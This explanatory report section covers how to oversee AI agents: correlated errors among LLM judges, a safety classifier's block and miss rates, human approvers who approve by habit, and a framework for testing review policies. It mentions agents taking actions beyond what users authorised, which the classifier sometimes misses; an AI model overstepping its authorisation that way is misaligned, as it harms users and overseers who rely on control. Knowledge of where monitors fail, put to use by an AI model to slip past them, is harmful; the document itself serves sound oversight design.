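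If the errors have a correlation of ρ and each model's error rate is q, the chance that both are wrong is

q² + ρq(1 − q).

With a correlation of 0.56 between the two models' errors, the chance that both are wrong is 0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.0736, or about 4.8%. The second model then catches only about 40% of the first model's errors. On the rest, both models give the same wrong answer, so no handoff happens.

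Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured that correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that whether the models shared a developer had little effect on the correlation for the leading models they tested.

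Adding more models helps less than it seems. For n models with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A rule that hands off only disagreements would have accepted the 9.1% of unanimous answers that were wrong.

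A model can be a better checker if it is less similar to the model it checks. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models' errors correlated at about 0.4 with one another but only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models. The smaller models were less accurate, however, so they would also raise more false alarms. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model, so a different design doesn't guarantee independent errors.

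Claude Code's classifier reduces one source of shared error. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to treat a dangerous action as safe. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

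In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers rejected only 6 (5%) of the 116 it allowed, so a person who approves by habit adds little as a second check.

### What each rule assumes

| Rule | What has to be true | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support gate | Cases the model can't handle look different from its training data | Reviews of unfamiliar but easy cases | Familiar inputs that now lead to different outcomes |
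| Checkpoint by consequence | The system can identify irreversible actions, and reviewers read what they approve | A review of every such action, including correct ones | Harm from several minor steps |
| Random audit | Auditors are right, and errors are common enough to appear in a sample | Reviews of mostly correct work | Most individual errors, and rare disasters |
| Independent check | The checker's errors differ from the model's | Extra computation and false alarms | Mistakes that both make |

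The rules fail in different situations, so an organisation can combine them. A bank might require approval for every large transfer its agent makes and have auditors sample the small ones. None of the assumptions in the table concerns the model's confidence, but the organisation still needs to test each one on its own cases.

### Choosing a policy by cost and then testing it

READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues used for the clinical audits, provides a procedure for this kind of test:

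1. Run the agent on representative cases and record which results are right.
2. On one part of the cases, find the cheapest review policy that reaches the required reliability, with a margin for safety.
3. Fix that policy and apply it to the remaining cases.
4. Approve the policy only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability meets the requirement.

Reliability here means the combined accuracy of the agent and its reviewers. If the agent handles a share c of cases with accuracy a, and reviewers resolve the rest with accuracy h, reliability is c·a + (1 − c)·h.

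For the clinical audits, Chatrath and colleagues chose each policy on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. They required 76% reliability and used a margin of 5 percentage points. The policy for GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases to reviewers, the lowest share of any system. Its measured reliability was 76.2%, but it failed because the lower bound was 72.5%. It would have needed to send 32.0% of cases to reviewers to pass. Across all the reliability targets tested, 95% of policies passed with the margin and 46% passed without it.

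The framework also shows how accurate reviewers must be for a policy to pass. GPT-5.5's policy would still pass if reviewers resolved only 66.1% of cases correctly instead of the assumed 90%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's needs at least 89.0%. An organisation could measure its reviewers' accuracy and reject any policy that requires a higher level.

The clinical test compared only confidence thresholds, but READY can also evaluate checkpoints and other rules. One set of saved runs is enough to evaluate rules that apply after the agent has finished. A checkpoint that interrupts the agent changes what it does next, so developers have to run the agent again under each policy. They also need new runs after any major change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles.
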